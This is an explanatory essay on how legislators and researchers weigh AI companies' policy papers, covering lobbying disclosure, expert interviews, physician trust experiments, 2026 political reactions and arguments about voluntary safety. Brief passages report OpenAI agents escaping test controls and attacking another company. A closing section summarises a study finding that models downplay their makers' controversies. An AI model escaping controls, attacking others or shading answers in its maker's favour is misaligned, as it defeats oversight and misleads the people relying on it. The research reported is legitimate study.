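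The law also does not treat material that a company distributes to the public as a lobbying contact. Anyone can read a published blueprint, though lobbying filings may show little about it. If the company's lobbyists instead take a draft bill to a congressional office, the filings may show the subject and the cost, but nobody outside the office can read the request. Researchers need both the published proposals and the filings, and even together these would not have revealed the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's draft.

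Election filings name a super PAC's donors, but some of those donors are organisations that don't disclose where their own money came from. The filings also can't show whether a donor gave because of AI regulation, taxes or something else.

A leak can supply the missing text, but the leaker decides what the public sees and when. Anthropic's draft became public and no comparable bill from Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI did, so Anthropic looks less consistent than companies whose private requests remain unknown. Some of those requests may be weaker than Anthropic's draft, or they may match the companies' papers exactly. Legislators could correct this imbalance by publishing any bill text a company gives them.

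A draft may also be an opening bid. Negotiators usually ask for more than they expect to get, so a company that wanted strict regulation would start with a strict bill and make concessions later. Mowshowitz therefore read the weak draft as a bad sign about what Anthropic would finally accept. But a company that needs votes from legislators who distrust regulation may start with a bill they can support and hope that others will strengthen it. Anthropic's comments on amendments would help show which explanation is right, especially its comments on an amendment to license evaluators, which would make the bill stricter without changing the preemption that sceptical members want.

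## How officials and researchers judge company papers

A legislator who receives a company's paper usually can't see what the company's lobbyists are asking for in private, so she has to decide how far to trust the paper. There is little direct evidence on how officials decide this. Researchers have interviewed people who work on AI policy, but most experiments on trust in sources with a stake in the outcome have asked doctors to judge drug trials.

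### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of how industry gains influence. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and Britain. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows in how many interviews participants named each channel of influence as important.

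| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety practices as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Paying for research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Shaping news coverage |
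| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money from a venture capital firm |
| Information overload | 1 | Many industry comments on a federal risk framework |

Policy papers mostly serve to set the agenda, the channel of influence that experts named most often. A think-tank executive worried that voluntary practices such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California, New York and Illinois have since made safety frameworks compulsory, so the executive's prediction was good, whether or not the result was bad for the public. Only one interview mentioned information overload, Wagner's concern, and citation counts in comments to regulators also gave it little support.

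The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Khan had a similar worry about OpenAI's plan to help CAISI decide how to measure recursive self-improvement.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hurt competitors, the behavior Stigler's theory of regulation describes. An economist at a think tank thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

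The counts measure the interviewees' opinions rather than actual influence. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Most of the major company papers appeared after the interviews. Wei and colleagues noticed that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. Critics found a new example in Anthropic's draft bill two years later.

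Later work raises stronger concerns. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture, because they know little about the technology and seek advice from dominant companies with a stake in the outcome. This risk is a reason to draft laws carefully, but a weaker reason to delay them, since the weakened laws in California and New York did not prevent a stricter one in Illinois.

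### What former regulators valued

Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024) surveyed 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency about what affected their work on rules. According to Tran and colleagues, the regulators valued comments with data and technical recommendations. By that standard, Anthropic's framework should be more useful to an agency than OpenAI's Economic Blueprint.

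The result may not carry over to AI. Environmental regulators can often compare a company's pollution figures with measurements from elsewhere, whereas the only data on an unreleased model may come from its developer. Former officials' accounts of their own judgement can also be flattering, since few would say that they paid most attention to whoever was likely to sue.

Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Furnas, LaPira and Wang found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties rely on largely different scientific literature. Only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. Staffers from different parties may therefore disagree about which sources to trust before they read a company's paper. There seems to be no survey of how much legislators or their staff trust policy papers from AI companies.

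### Experiments with doctors

An experiment can separate the effect of a source's name from the effect of its argument by changing the name and keeping the text fixed. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of trials of invented drugs for cholesterol, diabetes and angina to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. Each doctor rated three summaries, one each with strong, middling and weak methods. The summaries listed the funder as a large drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the government's medical research agency), or didn't mention a funder.

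The researchers reported the results as odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to give a favourable rating. The last column shows the effect of each ratio if half the doctors would otherwise have given a favourable rating.

| Comparison | What doctors rated | Odds ratio | Instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak methods, against middling | Willingness to prescribe | 0.64 | 39% |
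| Strong methods, against middling | Willingness to prescribe | 3.07 | 75% |
| Company funding, against no named funder | Rigour of the trial | 0.63 | 39% |
| Company funding, against no named funder | Confidence in the results | 0.71 | 42% |
| Company funding, against no named funder | Willingness to prescribe | 0.68 | 40% |
| Company funding, against NIH funding | Willingness to prescribe | 0.52 | 34% |

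Naming a drug company reduced doctors' willingness to prescribe about as much as a drop from middling to weak methods did. The doctors still paid attention to quality, and strong methods more than offset the effect of the company's name.

NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. This knowledge may have enlarged the effect, because people who know that a study is about funding will probably look for the funder's name and may want to appear suspicious of it.

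Other experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosing the funder matters. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of an invented antipsychotic about equally credible whether or not they saw that industry had paid for it. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive result. Psychiatrists who met drug company representatives or received company money rated the trial more credible, and those with more research experience rated it less credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* tested general practitioners and found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

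*Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes a very large drop in perceived credibility among 50 hospital clinicians. The researchers combined financial ties with ghostwriting, in which a company's hidden author writes a paper for someone else to sign, so the drop can't be attributed to financial ties alone. The clinicians gave both the data and the presenter lower ratings, although nothing in the text suggested that the data were wrong.

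### How much to discount

In Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012), Kesselheim said that doctors had marked down good and bad company-funded trials by similar amounts. He and his colleagues thought a trial's credibility should depend more on its methods than on its funder. If doctors distrust all company research, patients may miss out on drugs that work.

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* gives a reason the doctors might have been right. Readers can see a trial's size and design, but not the data a company withheld or the trials it never published. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one trial. If a company runs five trials and publishes only successes, it has about a 23% chance of getting at least one, and the published trial may have flawless methods. So it is reasonable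 to trust a company's trials somewhat less, even when the work is excellent. But examples of misconduct don't show how common it is, and nobody knows exactly how much less to trust them.

The same reasoning suggests that readers should trust some parts of a company policy paper more than others. Anyone can read OpenAI's clause on preemption and work out what it would do to state law, so it matters little who wrote it. But readers can't tell what OpenAI left out of its unpublished analysis of growth from AI investment. A staffer who distrusted everything from AI companies equally would also disregard Anthropic's fairly balanced summary of research on wage insurance.

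Changing who pays would not remove every bias. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* argues that a scientist's funding may be less a cause of bias than an effect of it, because sponsors choose people who already agree with them. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues the same about AI, saying that companies can support people whose sincere convictions happen to suit them. A sincere author can still be wrong, and a company's money can make a minority view look more popular than it is.

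Medical evidence is an imperfect guide to how officials judge company papers. Drug trials report results, while policy papers mostly make recommendations, and doctors have more training in judging trials than most legislative staff have in judging AI. No published experiment seems to have shown officials the same AI proposal under different names. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving staffers a clause on independent evaluators and attributing it to Anthropic, to a university or to nobody. Some staffers would get a sound version and others a version that let evaluators certify themselves. If Anthropic's name lowered the ratings of both versions equally, staffers would be judging the source more than the clause.

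### How Washington responded in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked for more government oversight. On 14 September, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President Vance urged caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reported that Republican legislators were growing more suspicious of the companies' motives.

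Others wanted Congress to act. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for colleagues with outside experts, and Senator Jon Ossoff campaigned for sweeping measures. Republican Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents attacked another AI company. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal then pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Both had wanted an AI law since 2023, so the idea did not come from the companies' latest appeals.

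Some legislators doubted Congress more than they doubted the companies. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, asked whether a Congress that couldn't pass a budget was likely to pass an AI law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". Even a company paper that people trust is unlikely to get Congress to act.

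The industry kept its access to the president despite the warnings. Two weeks after the "conspiracy" remark, Trump appeared with Johnson, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia following a White House meeting on AI. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

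By late October, Washington was losing patience with the industry's leaders, who were becoming a serious political liability, Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Early in 2024, Wei and colleagues had heard that executives' high social status made officials more receptive to their views. Status may still help a company get a meeting, but by the 2026 election a legislator had less to gain from appearing to agree with its chief executive.

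These reactions show that a call for regulation doesn't automatically win trust, even when the rules would constrain the company asking for them. Officials disagreed about where the companies' interest lay, and those who thought the warnings helped the companies had no reason to consider them brave. Politicians were also speaking to voters shortly before an election. Their statements are weak evidence of which company clauses their staff considered useful, and few addressed a specific proposal.

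### Safety claims as an argument against rules

Some researchers distrust both companies' policy proposals and the safety work the companies cite. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use real safety techniques to head off binding law, with voluntary measures taking the place of regulation. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

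Their main example concerns evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. In their account, the argument goes in a circle:

1. A company presents its evaluations as rigorous, so that a promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level looks dependable.
2. When a government considers binding rules, the company objects that the science of evaluation is too young.
3. Governments, universities and companies put money into improving the science.
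4. This work makes the voluntary promises look more rigorous, and the case for binding rules seems less urgent.

Companies have claimed both that their tests can warn them about dangers in their own models and that testing methods are still immature. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risks were "nascent". Amodei used a similar word in his 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The two claims are compatible, because a test can be good enough to warn a developer and still change too often for a legislature to write it into a statute.

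Yew and Judge are careful not to claim that the techniques fail to protect people, or that companies are necessarily insincere about them. This makes their argument fairer but also hard to test, since almost any voluntary safety measure could reduce the demand for law. One possible test is whether a company still supports a measure when a legislature wants to make it compulsory. OpenAI passed this test with the Illinois audits. Anthropic's record is mixed, because its draft bill was weaker on outside evaluation than its June framework.

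The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a related complaint about the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. AI Now saw the agreements as a sign that the government had accepted regulation led by industry's expertise. At the time, much of the industry was fighting SB 1047, although the bill required little more than documentation and review. The contrast between signing the agreements and fighting the bill applies to OpenAI, but less to Anthropic, which cautiously supported the amended bill.

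Officials can also trust companies too much. Yew and Judge cite European Parliament documents that say Constitutional AI "ensures" that a model follows its rules. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles. It can make a model more likely to follow those principles, but no training method yet guarantees that it will. The documents should have given Anthropic's description less weight.

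### What only the companies know

The best reply to critics like Yew and Judge is that companies know things about their models that nobody else does. A developer sees how a model behaves during training, before outsiders can use it, and knows which safeguards failed in its own tests. An official who ignored company papers because of the companies' interests would miss some of the earliest warnings of danger. When OpenAI described how its agents had escaped the controls on a test, Congress could use the description without accepting OpenAI's view of who should decide whether a model is released.

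Wei and colleagues agree that regulators need industry's expertise. A former staffer told them about a congressional hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had hired former senior officials who knew a great deal about cybercrime, and they gave legislators both useful information and points that suited the company. Legislators could not easily separate the two because both came from the same people.

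Companies also choose which facts to release, so a paper may be accurate in every detail and still mislead. Some interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that developers would not say what was in their training data. Others said that companies steadily supply examples of responsible use, which can make new rules look unnecessary.

The companies' private knowledge is therefore a better reason to make them disclose it than to follow their advice. Casper and colleagues argue that regulators' first goal should be to help people identify and study risks, and they list 15 policies for producing evidence. They distinguish these process rules, such as documentation requirements, from rules about what a model may do. A legislature can require documents before anyone agrees on how dangerous the models are. When the researchers compared Brazil,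 Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States in 2025, all had substantial room to adopt more of these policies.

Disclosure to the government doesn't always inform the public. Yew and Judge point out that Britain's AI Security Institute often withholds its test results, and whether a company acted on them, to protect security and intellectual property. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full report on how a model can help make a virus could help someone make one. But it may leave legislators with only the company's account.

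### Asking a model about its maker

A staffer may ask an AI system to summarise a company's paper, and the system may come from the same company. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models give more favourable responses about the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 prompts, and scored how favourable each response was. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

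Models from xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies more than those of other companies. The researchers found no evidence of this in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Models from xAI scored 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a model was always favourable to its maker and always unfavourable to the others. A bias of that size would be hard to notice in a single conversation, but it could affect millions of conversations.

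After reading about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, a Claude model advised the user not to change anything significant about their relationship with the company. This response was chosen because it was unusually favourable. The researchers don't know whether developers intended such behaviour, caused it by accident or failed to notice it emerging during training.

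The experiment used news stories, so it doesn't show that a model would distort a summary of its maker's policy paper. The newest models in it date from spring 2026, and later ones may behave differently. A staffer can still easily reduce the risk by asking models from two other companies to summarize OpenAI's blueprint, then checking the summaries against the original, including whether they mention that CAISI could not block a release.
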